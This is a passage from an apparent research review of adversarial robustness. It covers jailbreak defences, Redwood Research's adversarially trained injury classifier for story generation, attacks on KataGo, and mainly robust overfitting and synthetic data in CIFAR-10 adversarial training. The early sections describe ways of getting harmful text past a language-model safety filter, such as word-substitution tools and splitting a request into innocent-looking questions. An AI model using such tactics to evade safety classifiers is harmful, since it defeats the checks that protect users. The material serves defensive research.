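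Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, show how much this can help. They built a system to continue stories without injuring any character. One language model proposes the next sentence, and a classifier rejects it if it estimates more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. The classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this did little damage because the first model could propose another sentence. Human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. On ordinary text, the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 passages that contained an injury.

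Preventing a jailbreak may also be a simpler goal than classifying images correctly. An image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues take this argument seriously but doubt that it makes the problem easy. An attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge. Some newer defences look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's internal activity. Similar methods for detecting adversarial images seemed to work until researchers designed attacks to evade them.

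The white-box setting is another unusual requirement. Carlini suggested that the image problem may have been too hard because the attacker has full access to the model and can change any pixel. A company that keeps its model private can limit the number of queries, and a social network might ban someone after a single attempt to upload forbidden content.

Patching may also work well enough when the defender can update the model faster than attackers can adapt. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack method that does not depend on the current model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can collect and train on. A spam filter that learned to recognize deliberate misspellings was useful for this reason, although it did not stop all spam. The benchmark, by contrast, fixes the network before the attacker searches for its weaknesses.

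A system may not need a robust model. The survey *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) concludes that for many threats, attacks are too unlikely to justify making the model robust, or measures outside the model work better. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down, so the car must handle a missing sign anyway. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of safeguards protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test complex, secret systems.

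CIFAR-10's small size could also make patching seem less effective than it is. If the robust generalization gap comes largely from having only 50,000 training images, repairs might generalize better in models trained on far more data. But the number of attacked examples also matters for patching. Although language models train on enormous amounts of ordinary text, Ziegler and colleagues had only about 19,000 adversarial passages, two thirds of which were automatic paraphrases.

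Text might be easier to defend than images because it has fewer dimensions. Carlini compared a large image, with a million continuous values, to a text of a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000. There are about 10^5000 such texts, far fewer than the number of ways to alter a large photograph, but more than the 10^3780 allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 image. Carlini's main concern was that even if someone solved the problem for text, nobody would know how to confirm it.

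### Repairs to a text filter and a Go program

Ziegler and colleagues repaired their story filter in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the filter accepted. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the filter's score.

Training on all these attacks raised the average time that contractors needed to find another failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining failures had therefore been there from the start, whereas robust overfitting creates new ones.

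Redwood Research later judged the result more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, writing that training had not reduced the failure rate on random passages. In about 40 minutes, a researcher found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier accepted because it put the probability of an injury at only 0.10%. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' attacks.

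This is only weak evidence against repairing found attacks. The classifier was small and failed to fit even the adversarial examples it had trained on, and the developers updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to find new tactics. Redwood Research also argued that the most worrying AI failures would require skill, such as breaking into a data centre. A model can avoid those by not attempting them, whereas the story filter often failed because it did not recognise that someone had been hurt.

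In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a much more capable system, KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier attack had beaten KataGo in 97% of games by leading it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that amateurs can easily learn to see. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients.

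Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. KataGo learned to beat almost every attack it had trained on. But the ninth attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games using another version of the ring attack, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The versions looked much alike to people, but learning to beat one did not reliably help KataGo against the next.

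The repairs did make attacks harder. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the original attack won 97% of games against the unrepaired program, while a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won only 4% against the repaired one. That attacker still won 81% when the repaired program examined 512 positions per move. Private parameters and superhuman skill were therefore not enough for the repairs to stop every attack, although they may have helped. The experiment does not test the benefit of refusing to answer, because a Go program has to respond to each move.

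Because KataGo needed little computation to learn to resist any fixed attack, Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited them to nine rounds. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is about three to one, and the search for attacks runs at every update. Faster attacks would let researchers run many more rounds in Go, but image classifiers have had that advantage since 2017 and still fail on many new images.

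## Does adding images close the gap?

Adding training images raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding enough of them stops that accuracy from declining late in training. Researchers first added real photographs and later synthetic images, which help even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images.

### Photographs with guessed labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added photographs that nobody had labelled. An ordinary classifier is already accurate on clean images, so it can supply the labels. Their method, called self-training, has three steps:

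1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to guess a label for each new photograph.
3. Train a new network with TRADES on both sets together, treating the guesses as correct.

The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection, but most of the collection's images fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class for all other images, used its scores to pick 50,000 photographs for each of the ten classes, and left out any that resembled a test image.

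The network trained with these 500,000 photographs reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was higher too, at 89.7% against 84.9%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, so the photographs improve robust accuracy only if the network also trains on attacks.

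The guessed labels do almost as well as true ones. Carmon and colleagues compared the two on SVHN, which has 531,000 extra images with known labels. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached the same conclusion independently. They kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5% with the 4,000 images alone, 54.1% with the unlabelled ones added and 55.5% with every label restored. The unlabelled images therefore gave about 94% of the gain that the same images gave with labels. Even when half the added labels were wrong at random, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. Their explanation is that the network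 mainly learns from the added images to keep its answer constant around each image, and it can learn this from wrongly labelled images too.

The content of the photographs matters more. In the same experiment, 32,000 photographs from Tiny Images gave 48.6% robust accuracy instead of 54.1%. Uesato and colleagues then combined Tiny Images with all of CIFAR-10. Under a stronger attack, they found that 200,000 photographs gave 53.4% and 500,000 gave 49.0%. They blamed irrelevant photographs in the larger set. Carmon and colleagues, whose selection included the eleventh class, found that 500,000 photographs helped about twice as much as 100,000.

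Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison using Carmon and colleagues' selection process. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 photographs, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. They called the increase to a million harmful, but a drop of 0.2 points is within the normal variation between runs. The extra photographs probably added nothing, since the best matches were already in the set.

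### Photographs combined with other improvements

The same 2020 study measured several improvements with and without 500,000 added photographs. One was weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses that average for testing. The table gives robust accuracy, or the change in it, in per cent.

| | Original images only | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
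| 28-10 network, PGD training | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| Change from using TRADES | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Change from weight averaging | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Change from a smoother activation function | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| All three, with a 70-16 network | 57.1 | 65.9 |

The photographs added 7.6 points to the basic network and 8.7 to the best one, more than any other single change in the table. Their benefit did not shrink as the rest of the method improved, although part of the 8.7 points comes from tuning how often they appeared in training. Weight averaging added only half as much with the photographs as without them. Averaging helps partly by keeping robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping is less likely to miss the best network. This probably matters less when there are more images.

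### Synthetic images from the original 50,000

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the paper behind Rebuffi's leaderboard entries, replaced the dataset's photographs with a million images from a diffusion model. This raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points over training on the 50,000 original images. The synthetic images also gave better results than the originals when each set was used alone, but 500,000 real photographs helped more than the million synthetic images.

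*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) compared several generators, all trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The simplest fits a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and samples from it, which produces coloured blurs. VDVAE compresses images and reconstructs them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are trained to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. DDPM is a diffusion model.

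One test of whether the generators produced anything new compared 10,000 images from each generator with 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the generator's other images to find the closest match for each. For an ideal generator, the closest matches would be split evenly among the three sets.

| Source of a million added images | FID | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
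|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.4 |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 60.7 |

Even the blurry images seem to help, but the evidence is weak because the gain of 0.9 points is the best of several mixing ratios, and ten runs without added images had a standard deviation of 0.4. The gain from the diffusion model's images is far too large to be chance. With 100 million of them and five times as much training, a 70-16 network reached 66.1%, about the same as with 500,000 photographs.

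### From 50,000 to 50 million images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, EDM, whose images had an FID of 1.8. EDM can make an image of a requested class, so no classifier is needed to label it. With a million images, a 28-10 network reached 63.4% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7% for DDPM. Better images account for only part of this 2.7-point gain, since requesting the class added 0.9 points and slightly softening the labels added another 0.5.

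They then varied the number of synthetic images and kept the length of training fixed. Each of the 400 epochs used 15,000 original and 35,000 synthetic images, so a full run used about 14 million synthetic images, counting repeats. The second column below is 14 million divided by the number of images in each synthetic set. The other columns show robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Synthetic images | Average uses of each | Best epoch | Last epoch |
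|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 synthetic images. Without synthetic images, the network peaked at epoch 91 and then lost nine points, but with 500,000 or more, its best epoch was among the last few. Rice and colleagues had earlier used 500,000 photographs and still saw large swings and a worse final result. Wang and colleagues also used weight averaging, softened labels and a smooth learning rate schedule, which may have helped, but the run without synthetic images used the same settings and still lost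 nine points.

This fits the view that memorization causes the decline. But the network still saw each original image about 120 times, while in the run without synthetic images the decline began after it had seen each one 91 times. Repeating some training images heavily therefore does little harm if most of the others are fresh.

With synthetic images added, the robust generalization gap shrank because robust accuracy rose on test images and fell on training images. Wang and colleagues put the gap without synthetic images at nearly 60 points, but it can't have been more than 53.5 points, because robust test accuracy under the same type of attack was 46.5%.

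### The return on ten times as many images

The table also shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the length of training stays the same.

| Increase in synthetic images | Gain at the best epoch, in points |
|---|---|
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 7.1 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4.5 |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 1.3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.8 |
| 5 million to 50 million | 0.5 |

The set of a million images also differs from the larger ones because Wang and colleagues filtered only the smaller set. They started with 5 million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) drew a million at random from the same 5 million to avoid any bias from this selection.

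Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in robust accuracy to the network's limited capacity. Training length is at least as important, since a run that draws 14 million synthetic images leaves most of a 50-million-image set unused. When they trained on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs instead of 400, with larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without synthetic images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

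Robust accuracy rises more with extra images if training is also lengthened. A 70-16 network reached 65.5% with a million images and 70.7% with 50 million, or about 3.0 points per tenfold increase. The 50-million-image run was also five times as long, so the extra images don't account for all of the gain. With the older DDPM images, the gain per tenfold increase is about 1.3 points.

If robust accuracy rises 3 points with each tenfold increase in images, raising it from the record of 73.7% to 90%, roughly the estimate for people, would take about 80 trillion images instead of 300 million. That figure is optimistic, because the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that the returns will keep shrinking.

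### Why images without new information help

A generator trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has no other information about cats or trucks, apart from whatever its designers built into it. The images it generates still improve a classifier trained on the same 50,000 images. There are three main explanations.

One explanation is that the generator samples the range of possible images more densely. Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable around the images it trains on, and synthetic images add many more of these. The comparison of generators supports this explanation. DDPM's images were closest to a test image as often as to a training image, so they were not just copies. Mixup's blended images, which add little robustness beyond early stopping, were closest to a training image 90% of the time. But StyleGAN2 nearly matched DDPM on this test and had a better FID, so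 density and realism as measured here can't explain why its images gave a gain of only 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 for DDPM's.

Another explanation is that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones. Huang and colleagues cite evidence of this for images from diffusion models, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason they help. In their own measurements, a network trained with synthetic images needed 11 independent directions in its internal features to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained without them needed 14. Easier images could well explain why the late decline stops, since removing the hardest training images also stops it. But they explain the higher peak poorly, because Lee and colleagues gained only 1.6 points by removing the 10,000 hardest images, whereas adding a million EDM images gained nine.

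BigGAN's images also show that being easy to classify robustly is not enough to make generated images useful for training. A network trained only on them had robust accuracy about 52 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real test images, yet BigGAN was among the least useful generators. Wang and colleagues argue that some of EDM's images are instead hard to classify robustly. Their evidence is that robust accuracy on the training images fell as more were added, but it would fall anyway once there were too many images to memorize.

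The remaining explanation is that the generator has learned useful features, which the classifier then learns from the generated images. Huang and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on those features directly. They added a little noise to each training image, fed it to a frozen diffusion model, and recorded the model's internal activations. The classifier received the attacked version of the image, and an extra term in the loss rewarded it for producing features that a small network could map onto those activations. The diffusion model isn't needed after training.

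Both runs used 50 million synthetic images, so the vision transformer's rise from 71.31% to 72.03% came from the added features, which were activations from the diffusion model that had made the images. Even training on 50 million images therefore had not given the classifier everything useful in the diffusion model.

Without synthetic images, the same method raised a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%, a little over a quarter of the gain from a million EDM images on a similar network. The diffusion model's features therefore probably explain only part of why the images help. Training a network on noisy images is not enough to produce such features. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without feature matching.

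Dense sampling is the best supported of the three explanations for most of the gain. A direct test would compare equal-sized sets of easy and hard images from the same generator.

### What kind of shortage this is

These results support part of the claim that CIFAR-10 has too few images. Adversarial training on 50,000 images leads to severe overfitting, and adding images removes it. But the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues concerns what any learner could do with a given set of examples. A learner can also use the 50,000 images to train a generator, sample from it and then train a classifier, which reaches 70.7% robust accuracy. The original images therefore contained enough information for at least that much robustness, and the training method limited networks to 57% without synthetic images.

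Real images can still add information that a generator lacks. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Robust accuracy was 21.6% without synthetic images. It rose to 23.4% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.3% with a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The 31.3% may be too high, because the ImageNet generator could have trained on some of the test images. Even so, a generator seems to be a poor substitute for more photographs when the training set has only 500 per class.

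Once images are plentiful, the main difficulty is fitting the attacked training images, rather than carrying robustness over to new ones. In the 2021 comparison of generators, a network trained only on a million DDPM images had about 64% robust accuracy on new images from the same generator and 58% on real test images. The difference between synthetic and real images therefore accounts for about 6 points of its error, and the other 36 points remain even on images from the generator it trained on. Uesato and colleagues found in 2019 that when they added many photographs, robust accuracy was low even on the training images. Increasing the depth of their network from 34 to 106 layers raised its robust test accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

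## Do better training methods end robust overfitting?

Several training methods prevent the late fall in robust accuracy without extra training images. Stopping training early also avoids the fall, so a new method is most useful if it also raises the best robust accuracy reached during training. Some methods do only one of these two things. Most of the methods come with a proposed cause of robust overfitting, and these causes predict different results in some experiments.

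### Flat minima and weight perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights (its parameters) to lower the loss. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Researchers had already linked flat minima to good generalization in ordinary training. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, found a similar link in adversarial training. They moved a ResNet-18's weights in random directions and measured how fast the loss rose, running a new PGD attack at every point. The loss surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the robust generalization gap widened.

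Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights as well as to its images:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here ρ is the average loss on attacked training images, *w* the weights and *v* the change to them. The limit γ is 0.005 or 0.01 in the main experiments. Each training step has four parts:

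1. Attack a batch of images with PGD.
2. Move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch.
3. Compute the training gradient at the moved weights.
4. Undo the move and apply the gradient to the original weights.

This adds about 8% to the training time. Random changes to the weights are a poor substitute. They had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss surface as much, and changes that large made the network less robust.

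For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, AWP raised the best robust accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4% and the final accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%. But a network with a flatter surface is not always more robust. Among the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang first compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Raising γ to 0.02 flattened the surface further but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

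### Learned smoothing

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues smoothed both the network's outputs and its weights. They smoothed the outputs with self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the probabilities predicted by a teacher network of the same design. They smoothed the weights by averaging them from the first learning rate cut onward.

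Weight averaging raises peak robust accuracy but does not prevent the later fall. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) explains that older weights gradually lose their influence on the average, so the averaged model overfits too. Dong, Liu and Shang found that well-tuned distillation can prevent the fall without averaging. When they changed the averaging settings in the full combination used by Chen and colleagues, it did not reliably prevent the fall.

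### Images with a small loss

Yu and colleagues blamed robust overfitting on training images with a small loss, because removing those images ended the fall in robust accuracy. Removal also shrinks the training set, so their method, MLCAT, keeps the images but stops the network from fitting them closely. On CIFAR-10, it acts on every image whose loss is below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%, so MLCAT affects many images the network has not yet learned well.

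One version of MLCAT scales the loss of each small-loss image up to 1.5. Under 20-step PGD, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 56.9% robust accuracy from its best epoch to its last. Under AutoAttack, its best robust accuracy was 28.1%, almost 20 points below plain PGD training. Scaling the loss had made the network vulnerable to attacks that rescale its output scores. The other version perturbs the network's weights using only the small-loss images, and its gains remained under AutoAttack.

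AWP also works without singling out small-loss images, so the successful version is weak evidence for the small-loss explanation. Yu and colleagues also saw no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets, where most training images had a small loss, so a small loss is not harmful in itself. They argue that images become harmful when they are too easy for the strength of the attack.

### Training as an unbalanced game

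Wang, Li and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between a trainer, who lowers the loss, and an attacker, who raises it. At a high learning rate, they are in balance. Cutting the rate lets the trainer memorize the non-robust features that the attacker adds to training images.

To test this, they saved attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of the network. Without a learning rate cut, the versions from epoch 150 onward classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With a cut, they classified most of them correctly, but robustness on test images did not improve. The researchers also added non-robust features to the clean training images before adversarial training began. Stronger features made the late fall in robust test accuracy worse, and the effect was much smaller in runs without a cut. The fall also grew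 steadily as they increased the cut from none to a factor of 20.

The ReBAT method restores the balance by weakening the trainer. It cuts the learning rate less sharply and penalizes differences between the network's predictions and those of a copy with averaged weights. A variant, ReBAT++, also strengthens the attack after the learning rate cut, and it lowers clean accuracy by about three points on a ResNet-18.

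ReBAT can make longer training worthwhile again. Combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, it reached a final robust accuracy of 50.2% after 200 epochs and 51.3% after 500. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.1 points from the extra epochs.

### Curvature and the learning rate

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, a paper they have since rewritten, explain why a cut allows the loss surface to sharpen. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Gradient descent is stable in a direction only if the curvature λ there satisfies

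$$\lambda<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

where η is the learning rate and κ the momentum, which carries over part of each update to the next. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate thus keeps the network out of sharp regions, and each cut lets it into sharper ones.

Xu and Zhang found that the highest curvature rose about fourfold between the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and the second at epoch 150, while the noise in the gradients doubled. Their upper bound on the robust test loss includes the curvature multiplied by the random spread of the weights. A cut shrinks the spread, which is consistent with the brief improvement in robust accuracy that follows. Curvature and noise then grow, and this part of the bound rises along with robust test error. In ordinary training, curvature dropped close to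 zero after the second cut. They argue that a network cannot fit attacked images well without high curvature in a few directions.

The bound does not explain the whole curve. The second cut again sharply reduced the product of curvature and spread, but robust test accuracy continued to fall. The measurements do help explain AWP, which kept the curvature low. AWP also left the training loss high, so Xu and Zhang suggest penalizing curvature more selectively.

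### The claim that the loss function is at fault

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame robust overfitting on the loss that the attack maximizes, and Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeats the claim. Training aims to reduce classification errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so both the trainer and the attacker use a surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it helps the trainer, but the attacker can raise it without causing an error.

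Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can make it produce either of two outputs. The first output gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The answer is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. The answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes the loss would therefore produce the first output and miss the error.

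Their attack, BETA, maximizes the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It does this separately for every wrong class and keeps the result with the largest difference. A positive difference means the classifier has made an error, so the attack now targets misclassification directly. Training still minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the two sides optimize different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum. On nine leaderboard models, robust accuracy measured with BETA was within 0.2 points of that measured with AutoAttack.

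Training with BETA removed almost all of the late fall in robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues conclude that improper surrogates cause robust overfitting and that the correct formulation is enough to solve it. But BETA runs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, so its benefit could come from a stronger attack instead.

### Best and final accuracy

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the best and last saved copies of each network, in that order. The first seven rows come from Wang, Li and colleagues, who used AutoAttack. They did not rerun MLCAT, whose figures match those published by Yu and colleagues. The last three rows come from Robey and colleagues and give the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried. They did not try AutoAttack, so these rows can be compared only with one another.

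| Training method | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet (34-10) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.5 → 42.3 | 51.9 → 45.9 |
| Weight averaging | 49.9 → 43.8 | 52.7 → 46.3 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 49.8 → 49.4 | 53.6 → 53.6 |
| AWP | 50.1 → 49.9 | 53.3 → 53.4 |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | 50.7 → 50.3 | 54.7 → 54.6 |
| ReBAT | 51.1 → 51.2 | 54.8 → 54.8 |
| ReBAT++ | 51.5 → 51.4 | 54.8 → 54.9 |
| PGD (Robey and colleagues) | 43.6 → 39.5 | – |
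| BETA, 10 steps | 44.3 → 44.1 | – |
| BETA, 20 steps | 45.3 → 45.3 | – |

(A final figure can be slightly higher than the best one because Wang, Li and colleagues chose the best copy using held-back images and a different attack.)

Every method except weight averaging used alone nearly ends the fall in robust accuracy. Averaging still raises the peak on the ResNet-18 by 2.4 points, about as much as AWP does. BETA with ten steps ends the fall but raises the peak by only 0.7 points. With 20 steps it raises the peak more, but takes twice as much attack computation. Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.6 points between runs, so the differences among the better methods are mostly too small to rank them.

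### Which cause fits the experiments

The game and curvature explanations both predict that the fall will follow a learning rate cut, and it usually does. The surrogate explanation does not predict this timing, because the loss function is the same before and after the cut.

Wang, Li and colleagues reported that for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD, accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.0 points lower than under 20-step PGD at the best epoch and 3.9 points lower at the last. This gap should have grown if robust overfitting came from weaknesses that PGD misses. AWP and distillation also stop the fall in robust accuracy without changing what the attack maximizes, so a better surrogate isn't necessary. The game explanation can account for BETA's success too, since stronger attacks should help if that explanation is right.

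Li and Spratling (2022) propose another cause, which is that the network minimizes its loss on clean images. They reduced the fall in robust accuracy by penalizing the gradients of the loss. If they are right, adding a clean-image term to the loss should make robust overfitting worse, and *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that this did lower robust accuracy for two methods. But the evidence is mixed. TRADES already has a clean-image term, and in the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues it lost less robust accuracy than PGD on a ResNet-18 (1.7 points compared with 5.2) but more on the wide network (7.1 compared with 6.1).

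When Wang, Li and colleagues raised the attack budget to 10/255 or 12/255 after the learning-rate cut, robust accuracy fell less. At 16/255, the attack was so strong that it reduced robust accuracy. The game explanation predicts the smaller fall, whereas the label-noise explanation predicts a larger one unless the network can't memorize the more heavily altered images.

Lee and Chung varied the targets instead, first looking for training images that networks fail to learn robustly. Across six training methods and ten random seeds, all 60 ResNet-18 networks, at their best epochs, misclassified attacked versions of the same 5,217 training images. For the Wide ResNet (34-10), the number was 1,559. When they replaced up to 20% of the reliably learned images with unlearnable ones, the late fall in robust accuracy under PGD training grew.

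They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. One was the 70-16 network that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million synthetic images, and it was very confident about the unlearnable images. Its students lost 7.2 points on average after their peak and ended at 40.7% under AutoAttack. The other teacher was close to undecided about those images, and its students lost 0.5 points and ended at 50.6%. The two teachers differ in other ways, but across a larger set of public models, a teacher's uncertainty about these images was also strongly linked to more robust students.

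These results are evidence that confident targets for hard images cause much of the fall. They fit the small-loss explanation only if the damage occurs later, once the network's loss on those images is low. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports that leaving misclassified training images unattacked had little or no effect on the fall, which suggests that the attacks on those images are not the main cause.

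The proposed causes may largely describe the same event. After the learning rate is cut, the network can fit individual attacked images, the loss surface sharpens, and the loss on many of those images becomes small. Several of the successful methods limit this fitting. AWP leaves a high training loss, and after training with MLCAT and weight perturbation, the network assigned the correct class a probability of only about 40% on its training images. If the methods acted on separate causes, combining them should help more. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* combined MLCAT with temporal ensembling, which also restrains confidence on hard images, and found no gain in robust accuracy over MLCAT alone.

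### How much remains after early stopping

Comparisons at the last epoch exaggerate the benefit of these methods. ReBAT's final ResNet-18 is 8.9 points more robust than the final network from PGD training, but early stopping alone recovers 5.2 of those points. Compared with the best PGD network, the methods in the upper part of the table add 2.3 to 4.0 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.7 to 2.9 on the wide network. These gains are still larger than those Rice and colleagues got from the classic remedies, which added almost nothing beyond early stopping.

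Without added images, gains are similar on harder datasets. ReBAT raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 24.8% to 27.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.3% to 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

AWP helps much less when training includes many more images. Wu, Xia and Wang added AWP to TRADES and raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 56.2%. When they added it to the method of Carmon and colleagues, which uses TRADES with 500,000 extra images, AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The networks differ slightly in size, but that is unlikely to explain why the gain was so much smaller.

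With millions of synthetic images, robust accuracy no longer falls late in training, so a method can help only by raising the peak. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports that weight averaging still does this when added images have removed robust overfitting. In the 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, weight averaging added 0.7 points when training included added photographs. Weight averaging and weight perturbation would therefore each probably add between half a point and one point with millions of synthetic images, though this estimate extrapolates from experiments with 500,000 photographs. By comparison, a million good synthetic images added about nine points to a network that already used weight averaging and early stopping.

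## Does robustness carry over to kinds of attack not trained on?

Coverage also depends on how well a network resists changes that the training budget does not allow, such as rotations and colour shifts. To test this, researchers train a network against one set of allowed changes and attack it with another. The new attack may have a larger budget, use a different measure of the size of a change, or distort the image by warping it or adding fog. The attack is still white-box, so the attacker uses full knowledge of the network to search for the most harmful change of the new kind.

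Several of these tests measure a change by its L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. On CIFAR-10, an L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values by the full range or all 3,072 by about 1/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the second change. L1 attacks tend to concentrate on a few values, but they can sometimes succeed without doing so. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each value at 32/255, and L1 attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their success. The effect of such a cap varied more among adversarially trained networks.

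### From one norm to another

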